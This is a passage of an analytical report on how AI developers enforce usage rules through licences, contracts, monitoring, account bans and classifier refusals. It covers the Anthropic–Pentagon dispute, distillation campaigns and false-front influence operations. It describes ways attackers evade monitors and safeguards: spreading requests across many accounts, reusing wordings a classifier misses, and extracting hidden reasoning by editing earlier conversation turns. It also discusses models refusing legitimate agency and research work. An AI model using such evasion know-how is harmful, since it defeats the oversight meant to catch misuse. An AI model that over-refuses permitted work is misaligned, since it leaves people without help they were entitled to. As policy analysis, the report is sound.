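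That group includes Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2 per cent of the sample. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the models' documentation nor their licences mention it, so even a compliant user who downloads Qwen from Hugging Face may never learn that the policy exists.

Chae and colleagues identify further legal obstacles. US courts are sceptical of terms that appear only behind a link and that the user never accepted. A permissive licence may also contradict a usage policy that forbids certain purposes. The Apache licence, for example, grants broad rights without conditions on the purpose of use.

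The survey measures how often developers publish rules but doesn't track whether users break them. Meta's experience with its Llama models suggests that developers can struggle to enforce such rules. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta at first sent takedown requests to websites that hosted unofficial copies, then gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients contested the requests. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool for military use on Llama, which Meta's terms prohibited. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it had no account it could close to stop it.

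Policymakers have nevertheless built on such licences. When the US government asked about the risks of open models in 2024, Meta cited Llama 2's list of prohibited uses as one of its protections. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers of certain generative systems to make licensees preserve hidden labels in AI-generated content. If a developer learns that a licensee has disabled the labels, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Revocation could hurt a company that sells a branded product and wants to stay on good terms with its supplier, but someone running a downloaded copy in private can ignore it.

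### What the terms cost researchers

Researchers are among the people most likely to read the terms and worry about breaking them. Davidson and colleagues compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. They sorted the rules into 15 broad categories. Only four appeared in all five companies' terms: illegal activity, violence and hate, child safety, and abuse of the platform itself.

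| Provider | Categories covered, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15 |
| OpenAI | 13 |
| Google | 10 |
| DeepSeek | 8 |
| xAI | 7 |

A study that runs on several models has to comply with several usage policies, any of which may change during the study. Davidson and colleagues found the greatest difficulties in security research, computational social science and psychology, where researchers often have to guess what a company meant. OpenAI, for instance, prohibited predictions of whether a person will commit a crime based solely on personal traits or profiling. A criminologist testing whether a model makes biased predictions of that kind would have to ask the model to make such predictions.

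Anthropic's current policy prohibits creating false or misleading health information and states no exception for research. A psychologist who needs a set of false vaccine claims, to learn which warnings help people recognise them, can't be sure that the work is allowed, and a cautious university lawyer may advise against it. A propagandist who wants the same claims faces no such review, so the uncertainty deters careful users more than malicious ones, as adverse selection predicts.

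Some developers have also used terms to discourage scrutiny of their products. The image company Midjourney once warned users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You." At the time, researchers were investigating whether image models reproduced copyrighted works. Henderson and Lemley report that Midjourney removed the sentence after researchers complained about its chilling effect. In September 2024, OpenAI threatened to ban users who tried to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning.

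In a 2024 paper that Henderson and Lemley cite, Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, a commitment by developers not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith. The idea came from computer security, where many companies promise not to pursue researchers who report flaws responsibly. Anthropic's policy of November 2026 is narrower because it prohibits intentionally bypassing Claude's safeguards without the company's prior authorisation. Its general exemption for security research covers systems that the researcher owns or has permission to test, which excludes Claude for most outsiders. Requiring permission can help Anthropic distinguish testers from attackers, but it also lets the company choose who examines its product.

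### When the customer is stronger than the supplier

Contract terms change how a business behaves because it fears losing its supplier. But in a 2026 case involving the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), the supplier had more to fear than the customer.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Claude Gov, the version for national security work, had fewer rules than the commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. Anthropic kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the military usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk scores that Claude Gov recorded for them, and the tool that produced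 the scores couldn't intervene.

A model's refusals proved harder for a government agency to ignore than contract terms. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic had to work with the agency and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The refusals constrained the agency even though it had promised nothing, but they also obstructed legitimate work.

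In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

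Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth answered that no supplier should hold "veto power" over military operations, and that the law and the elected government should set the limits. A Pentagon official also testified that in December 2025 Anthropic had proposed that the military call the company in real time when it wanted an exception. A commander in the middle of an operation would have good reason to dislike that arrangement. But the judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

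On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon had been worth up to $200 million. The company told the court in Washington that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

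OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. That deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which suggests that the way the model was deployed, as well as the contract, was meant to limit its use. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the layer as "safety theater". He had just lost the customer to a competitor, so his view is weak evidence of how well the layer works. In principle, a safeguard that the supplier controls could prevent uses that a contractual promise fails to prevent. But it would have to recognise forbidden surveillance from the text of a request, and the customer would have to accept software that might refuse an order.

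*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that a majority of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to block uses the Pentagon considered authorised. But the US District Court for the Northern District of California had evidence that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before deployment. The fear is more plausible for future models than for one already deployed, since Anthropic decides how to train the next version.

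The Pentagon fought hard over a clause that Anthropic could neither monitor nor enforce, perhaps because it expected its own officers and lawyers to obey the clause. Large institutions generally obey contracts they have signed. Hegseth's language suggests that he also objected on principle to a company setting the terms. Still, the clause did not secure the limit. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, so refusing to supply Claude may have changed which model the military used more than how it used AI.

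The courts have so far disagreed about the punishment. On 27 August 2026 the California judge ruled mostly for Anthropic without a trial. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the supply chain statute. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different statute. The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term (extract in Reason, *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). The dissenting judge thought that the statute did not authorise the action.

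On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Neither case will force the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's two prohibitions. Even the California judge agreed that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier, so the remaining dispute is over how far the government may punish a company that refuses its demands, beyond taking its business elsewhere.

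## Where monitoring and account bans change behaviour

Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, so it had to rely on the Pentagon's promise. On its ordinary service, it can monitor what people do and close their accounts, which changes the behaviour of some users who ignore contract terms. Monitoring works best when misuse takes many requests and a new account is expensive, so it does little against someone who needs only one good answer or can buy another account for a few dollars.

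### From a flag to a ban

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, leads on abuse come from automated detection, enforcement staff, outside partners and public information. Users also report it. Investigators then review the activity, try to identify who is behind it, ban the accounts involved and use what they learn to improve detection.

Identifying the person behind an account often means linking it to other accounts. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an account used to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The operator logged in through proxies, or relay servers, that a banned group of accounts had also used. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. The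 customer who drafted the grant application had used the account for about an hour.

Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated policy violations, breaches of the terms of service and signing up from an unsupported location among the grounds for a ban. In serious cases, Anthropic also informs other developers or the authorities, and the authorities can prosecute. A banned user can appeal by logging in with the closed account and filling in a form.

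### Patterns that a single request doesn't show

A refusal is usually based on one request or conversation, whereas monitoring can compare thousands across many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, use real data and show its complete reasoning. Any business analyst might send that prompt, but if hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, somebody is probably collecting training data for another model.

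Fraud can be just as hard to detect from a single conversation. In April 2026 a China-based studio was using Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on its dating apps. Over two weeks they talked to at least 25,000 real users, who had to pay for messages beyond a quota. The studio advertised the service as fully human. Its instructions to Claude read like ordinary role play, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. Investigators could see the deception only when they looked at the whole operation.

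A weak monitor is also useful against someone who has to make many requests. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* considers someone who needs 100 answers to make progress on a biological weapon. If the monitor has a 5 per cent chance of catching each request, its chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. Someone who needs only 10 answers has a 60 per cent chance of getting them all unnoticed.

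The calculation assumes that each request has an independent chance of detection. In practice, an attacker who finds a wording that the monitor misses can reuse it. Redwood Research hopes to ban attackers before they find one. An attacker can also spread requests across accounts. If he sends one request from each of 100 accounts, he loses about five accounts and gets about 95 answers, unless the developer links the accounts. The proposal therefore includes identity checks, which make it hard to hold more than one account.

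Bans also come too late for some crimes. Anthropic's September report describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. They attacked other organisations for about three weeks using a victim's stolen API key, a code that gives software access to a model at the owner's expense. In one break-in, they went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

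### Why most flags are wrong when misuse is rare

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector flags 99 per cent of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags only 0.5 per cent of the rest. That gives 99 correct flags and about 5,000 false ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of the flags are correct. Most flags are wrong because there are almost 10,000 innocent accounts for every malicious one.

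If every flag led directly to a ban, the developer would ban about 50 innocent users for each offender. Suppose instead that a reviewer checks every flagged account, confirms 95 per cent of the malicious ones and clears 98 per cent of the innocent ones. A second, equally good reviewer then independently checks the accounts that remain.

| Stage | Malicious accounts still flagged | Innocent accounts still flagged | Flags that are right |
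|---|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | 99 | 5,000 | 2% |
| First review | 94 | 100 | 48% |
| Second review | 89 | 2 | 98% |

The two reviews clear nearly all the innocent users but also let ten more offenders go. At ten minutes an account, the first review takes about 850 hours. The second review is probably less effective than the table indicates, because two people reading the same conversation tend to make the same mistakes. A second review helps more if the reviewer has new evidence, such as payment records or links to other accounts.

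The same detector performs much better against common offences. If 10,000 of the million accounts belonged to resellers, it would flag 9,900 of them and 4,950 innocent accounts, so two-thirds of its flags would be correct before anyone reviewed them.

The problem nearly disappears for known images of child abuse, because software can compare an upload with digital fingerprints of those images. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such material, in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Of these, 12,614 came from fingerprint matches and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new images.

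Heavy users are more likely than occasional ones to be falsely flagged. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, a biologist who sends 1,000 requests has a 63 per cent chance of at least one flag. In Redwood Research's proposal, a human expert therefore examines flagged requests before anyone loses access.

### When a banned user comes back

A ban removes an account, but the person can open another. Let k be the cost of a new account in money and effort, n the number of exchanges (a request and its answer) that the user gets before the next ban, and g the value of each exchange to him after paying for use. He returns as long as

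**n·g > k**

The ban deters him only if a new account costs more than the use he expects to get from it, which means the account cost per exchange, k/n, must be higher than g. A developer can raise k by making accounts harder to obtain or lower n by banning faster. Making accounts ten times as expensive has the same effect as banning ten times as fast. The developer can also lower g by making the answers less useful for the forbidden purpose.

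A ban can be a large loss for someone who uses one account under his own name. He may lose his saved work, and if he respects the rule against opening another account, he loses all access. A ban matters less to a reseller, who treats accounts as stock he expects to replace.

#### What each exchange cost the companies that copied Claude

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

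The 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. If each account cost $10, which is an assumption, the accounts would have added 1.5 cents to the cost of an exchange and cost $240,000 in total. At $100 each, they would have added 15 cents per exchange and cost $2.4 million, which a company training an advanced model could probably still afford.

Later campaigns varied widely. The figures for Alibaba, the developer of Qwen, come from a letter Anthropic sent to US senators in June, described in TIC's en la Web's *25.000 cuentas falsas para clonar Claude* (2026). The figures for Moonshot and Xiaomi, both from 2026, come from Anthropic's September report.

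| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account | Account cost per exchange, at $10 an account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers, reported in February | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 | 1.5 cents |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270 | 3.7 cents |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150 | 0.9 cents |
| Moonshot, one ten-day period | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 18 cents |

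Moonshot's low number of exchanges per account doesn't prove that Anthropic banned it faster. Moonshot was secretly passing its own customers' requests to Claude, and it may have spread them across many accounts to avoid attention. The costs in the last column could also be too high, because several buyers often shared accounts.

Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China, so the developers mostly went through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the extraction with unrelated customers' requests. In November 2026, sellers in Chinese-language channels offered access to Claude at about 6 per cent of the official rate, according to Dekker's *How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market* (2026). If an exchange officially costs 10 cents, the seller receives 0.6 cents. At 670 exchanges per account, he loses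 money if he pays more than about $4 per account. His customers would notice only a brief interruption or a slightly higher price after a ban.

The value of an exchange, g, also varies. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that a little data from a leading model can greatly improve a skill that a developer isn't yet equipped to train. But most distillation is routine processing of existing data, which many other models could do. A moderate re-entry cost may therefore end the routine use of Claude without stopping the extraction that concerns Anthropic most.

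#### How Anthropic traced them, and whether the bans worked

Anthropic linked the accounts in the February cases through their IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic used request metadata to trace them to particular researchers at the company. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

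In response, Anthropic built detectors for extraction and for coordinated accounts, shared technical evidence with other developers, cloud companies and authorities, and tightened checks on the student, start-up and security-research programmes that fraudsters had exploited most. It also tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against the whole group, instead of banning accounts one at a time. This prevents the organisation from moving its work to other accounts, but only if Anthropic finds all of them. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. At $10 an account, the loss would have been about $50,000.

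The campaigns grew after February. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. DeepSeek, which had about 150,000 exchanges in the February report, accounted for over 12 million in 14 days of July. Counts for five developers between March and July total about 190 million, compared with 16 million in February. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that bans had deterred anyone.

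Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave the first evidence of a decline in October, reporting that new methods had cut the data that distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's measure, the number of "reasoning tokens" extracted. These tokens are pieces of the text that Claude writes while working out an answer.

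Bans were one part of this. Anthropic closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack, as 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports. But several of the other measures lowered the value of an account:

- Claude gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. In Anthropic's tests, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on a set of real software problems, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent.
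- Classifiers block attempts to extract the full reasoning. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests that its more accurate safeguards block, so failed attempts cost money.
- On some newer models, API accounts created after 31 August cannot edit the earlier part of a conversation, a common way of extracting the reasoning. A replacement account is therefore worth less to a distiller than the older one he has lost.

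The October result suggests that bans work better when technical blocks have already reduced what each account yields. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so the count would also fall if a distiller learned to look like an ordinary customer. The measures also required some developers to update their software, and the few honest users who trigger a block by mistake must pay for the blocked request.

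Anthropic also says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens' worth of paid requests from distillers. Other developers may therefore be tempted to look for distillers less carefully.

### When exposure matters more than the ban

A banned propagandist can open another account or write his own text. But he depends on his audience not knowing who he is, and a new account doesn't restore his anonymity once he has been exposed.

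On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian group secretly controlled the Social Research Center, a supposed research organisation in Latin America, through an invented person named Mia Clark. The group mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so the operators used virtual private networks to hide their location.

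ChatGPT had only a minor role in producing the propaganda. The operators mainly used it to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Much of the center's published work seems to have been original research by local employees. They apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The ban took away a tool for writing reports, and the announcement gave those employees a reason to resign and showed editors who was behind the center.

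The internal reports were more useful to OpenAI's investigators than the propaganda would have been, because the operators described their own work. The reports revealed influence campaigns not previously attributed to Russia, according to Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*. The operators said that news outlets had picked up their false stories, though people reporting to a boss have reason to exaggerate their success.

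The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the Iranian group used seven invented Western journalists and published nearly 100 articles. Once editors know the names, the group has to build new identities with a believable record of work, which takes longer than opening a ChatGPT account. Exposure therefore makes the next campaign harder to run, which raises c in the deterrence condition, even if the operators still face no personal penalty.

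OpenAI had made a similar discovery in August. Its report *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how AI-written social media posts led investigators to a fake research institute, supposedly based in Israel. The institute's website contained copied academic work and an index that ranked countries' "sovereignty" in a way that flattered Russia. OpenAI judged that the campaign had reached relatively small audiences.

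OpenAI's announcements don't show whether the operators gave up, so the argument for exposing them rests on how such operations work. Other operators can also learn from the publicity how these ones were caught. A developer might therefore watch a group quietly for a while, but the group can keep misleading people in the meantime.

### What the ban statistics measure

Anthropic publishes counts of bans and appeals every six months. The counts cover the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). In July, it published the figures for early 2026.

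| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In 2025, Anthropic banned 2.14 million accounts and reversed about 2,700 bans. In the first half of 2026, it banned about 63,000 accounts a day, so software must have made most of the decisions without a human investigation.

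Bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, but misuse may not have risen by as much. A single reseller with 20,000 accounts can produce 20,000 bans. The two latest reports also list breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported regions as grounds for enforcement, while the earlier ones list only breaches of the usage policy.

The last column shows the share of appeals that succeeded. No AI Lockout, an anonymous campaign by users, puts this at "about 3.3%" for late 2025. The success rate of appeals does not measure the false-positive rate, which is the share of all legitimate accounts that the developer wrongly bans, or the share of bans that are wrong.

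Suppose a service has 100 million legitimate accounts and bans 1 million accounts, 50,000 of them by mistake. Appeals come from 10,000 of the wrongly banned users and 25,000 users who deserved their bans. The developer reverses 3,000 of the mistaken bans and no others. In this case, 8.6 per cent of appeals succeed, but 5 per cent of the bans were wrong, and the false-positive rate (the share of legitimate accounts that were banned) is 0.05 per cent. If resellers filed another 200,000 appeals that all failed, the share of successful appeals would drop to 1.3 per cent, although the developer had made the same number of mistakes.

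Many wrongly banned users never appeal, and some who do are turned down. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, someone suggests to one user that his appeal may have been handled before OpenAI rolled out a broader fix for a mass suspension on 5 July 2026. Reviewers can also restore accounts that deserved to be banned.

The rise to 10.6 per cent in 2026 could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it became better at admitting them, and the counts can't distinguish between the two. If most overturned bans were errors, the counts do show that Anthropic wrongly banned tens of thousands of accounts in six months. To estimate the real error rate, the company could have reviewers who don't know the original decision reassess a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed.

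### What monitoring costs honest users

A wrongful ban can do more harm than a wrongly refused request, because the user loses the use of the whole account. In *Pro account mistakenly banned on June 25, many affected users still waiting* (2026), a paying ChatGPT user says that he lost several days of study and personal projects and had no answer to his appeal. Complaints like this are one-sided and can't show how often mistakes happen, but they do show why a fast appeal is valuable. Anthropic lets banned consumers log in to export their data, which at least saves their past work.

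Wrongful bans also cause adverse selection, because compliant users who lose their accounts stay out, while resellers replace theirs for a few dollars.

Everyone the developer monitors loses some privacy, including people it never flags, and the net-value formula leaves this loss out. Redwood Research suggests removing some personal details before human reviewers see a conversation, but thinks users of powerful models should not expect privacy. Governments can also obtain stored conversations. In 2024, Anthropic received between 0 and 99 US national security letters, orders and directives, covering between 0 and 99 accounts. These ranges are too wide to show whether such demands are common.

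Monitoring can expose people who never chose to use the service. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude, and Anthropic's investigators found passwords, internal company code and police surveillance work in those requests. One engineer at a Chinese state-owned company could not have known that an American company could read what he typed into Moonshot's Kimi.

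Redwood Research suggests putting advanced biology in a separate service with identity checks and close human review, so that only people who need those answers have to accept the extra scrutiny. Hacking is harder to separate because ordinary programming draws on many of the same skills, so a developer would have to monitor its main service.

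## Where model refusals change behaviour, and whom they block by mistake

Unlike a lawsuit or a ban, a refusal works without identifying the user, so it is the strongest control against people who are judgment-proof. But it also stops many people with good reasons to ask, because a system that doesn't know who its users are can't make allowances for them.

### How the blocks work

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by rewarding it when it does, until it also refuses similar requests it has never seen. They use separate classifiers too, which can block an answer even when the model doesn't refuse.

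Anthropic's classifiers start from a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, it allows college chemistry homework and forbids help with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. Anthropic generates artificial conversations from these rules and trains the classifier on them. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a version with two stages. First, a probe that takes little compute screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a conversation. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier, which reads the question and the answer together and decides whether to block. A false alarm from the probe only triggers this second check, so the probe can be set to flag exchanges on slight suspicion.

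In Anthropic's tests, the first generation of these classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's safety training from 86 to 4.4 per cent. People can still bypass such safeguards, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant.

### What a request doesn't show

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that developers expect too much of refusals. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that whether an answer is dangerous depends mostly on where and how somebody uses it, which the model has no information about. For example, a phishing email may tell an employee about an urgent deadline and ask her to click on a link. Only the web page behind the link is malicious, and the criminal leaves that out of the prompt. To avoid writing any phishing emails, a model would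 have to refuse to write emails at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern elsewhere. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context himself. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask is ordinary laboratory biology. They therefore want the main defences placed where attacks arrive, such as in the filters that scan incoming email. They accept a few exceptions, above all sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user intends.

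Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system around it. The deterrence condition, b > c + p·s, shows why. A block can work by raising c, the effort of getting around it, until a particular person no longer finds the attempt worthwhile, even if misuse remains possible. Anthropic gave a similar aim when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It wanted to make any remaining ways around its safeguards slow and costly enough that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale.

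This reply works only where the request itself reveals a harmful purpose. The phisher's request doesn't, so he has no safeguard to defeat and c stays at zero however good the classifier is. Someone who asks for working ransomware has to disguise the request or split it into parts, which takes time and may make the answer less useful.

One part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker now. They wrote that a model's refusal withheld little because information on creating pathogens was readily available online. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 could give a malicious user biological capabilities that the user could not find elsewhere. A refusal by such a model withholds much more, though it is still hard to tell researchers from attackers.

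### Grok before and after a technical block

Refusals are well suited to preventing fake nudes of real people made without their consent. A photograph doesn't show whether the person in it has agreed, so a model has to refuse all such edits or make some of the abusive ones. Narayanan and Kapoor say that models lack context such as consent, but they still consider a blanket refusal to generate nudes a worthwhile trade-off. Honest users lose little by it, far less than they would from a ban on writing emails.

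For several weeks xAI's chatbot Grok had no effective block of this kind and, whatever the company's terms said, put women from users' photographs into bikinis and sexual poses on request on the social network X. The New York Times (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them, or 41 per cent, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, used a broader definition that included men and children. It estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, including about 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

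xAI then restricted the tool in two steps. On 9 January 2026 it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, though anyone could still use the separate Grok app without a subscription, as Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported. On 14 January X announced that it had blocked Grok from generating sexualised images in public posts.

The evidence on what happened next is weak. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested Grok with prompts after the change. They found that its public account no longer produced "the same flood" of sexualized images, but the chatbot still made them, even when told that the subjects were vulnerable or would be humiliated (Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*). A think tank's mid-January analysis found that an overwhelming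 majority of the user-generated content it examined still showed nudity or sexual activity (Desmarais, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*). None of these reports gives a total comparable to the 1.8 million, so they can't be used to calculate how far the number fell.

The direction of the change is fairly clear for public posts, and it fits the prediction that casual abusers mostly stop at a small obstacle. But the subscription requirement, government investigations and bad publicity arrived in the same few days as the block, so the change can't be attributed to the block alone. Some users may also have moved from the public account to the private chatbot, where outsiders can't count the images. Even that would spare the victims some harm, since a picture posted under a woman's own photograph humiliates her in front of people she knows.

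### Where to set the threshold

A classifier scores each request, and the developer sets the threshold score at which it is blocked. A lower threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

Suppose a developer could choose a stricter setting that misses 1 per cent of harmful requests instead of 5 per cent, but blocks 3 per cent of harmless requests instead of 0.5 per cent. Because harmful requests are rare, the setting would block many more additional harmless requests than harmful ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newer classifier for weapons-related requests flagged 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic, or 500 requests in a million. Many of those flags were probably false, so 100 harmful requests in a million is a reasonable guess.

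| Per million requests, 100 of them harmful | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 1.9% | 0.3% |

The strict setting stops four more harmful requests and blocks about 25,000 more harmless ones, or 6,250 for each harmful request stopped. If a wrongful block costs a user $2 of her time, the change costs $50,000. It is worthwhile only if each of the four requests would have caused more than $12,500 of harm. If half of the people making harmful requests would get the same help elsewhere, that threshold doubles to $25,000. A developer would easily accept that cost to guard against biological weapons, but accepting it to stop misleading campaign leaflets would be absurd.

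The answer is different for a service where misuse is common. If 1 per cent of requests were harmful, the same setting would stop 400 more harmful requests and block 24,750 more harmless ones, or about 62 for each harmful request stopped. The average harm would then have to exceed only $124 to justify the setting. A single threshold for all subjects and customers is therefore likely to be wrong for most of them.

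The table counts each request separately, so it doesn't account for users who retry after a refusal. A misuser who keeps rewording his request needs an average of 20 attempts to get past the lenient setting and 100 to get past the strict one, if the attempts are independent. The strict setting therefore takes him five times as long and gives the developer's monitors five times as many suspicious requests to notice. In practice the attempts aren't independent, because he can reuse whatever works. An honest user is more likely to give up after the second or third refusal.

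An average error rate also does not show which users are wrongly blocked. The first version of Anthropic's classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5 per cent of questions from a general chemistry test but 26 per cent from one at PhD level, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). If chemists send one request in a thousand, and a classifier wrongly blocks half of their requests and nobody else's, the overall error rate is only 0.05 per cent.

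Developers can reduce the trade-off by building a better classifier, but until they do, someone has to choose how strict the existing one should be. Between two generations of its classifier, Anthropic cut wrongful refusals across all traffic from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent while making the system harder to bypass. *Constitutional Classifiers* also found that larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes on specialist chemistry at the same level of protection.

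### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

Anthropic put very strict classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. They distinguished it from Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model but was offered only to a small group of trusted organisations because of its skill at hacking. When the classifiers flagged a Fable 5 request concerning cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead and the user received a notice. This fallback makes a mistaken flag less harmful, because the user gets a poorer answer instead of none. In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5 per cent of sessions included a fallback.

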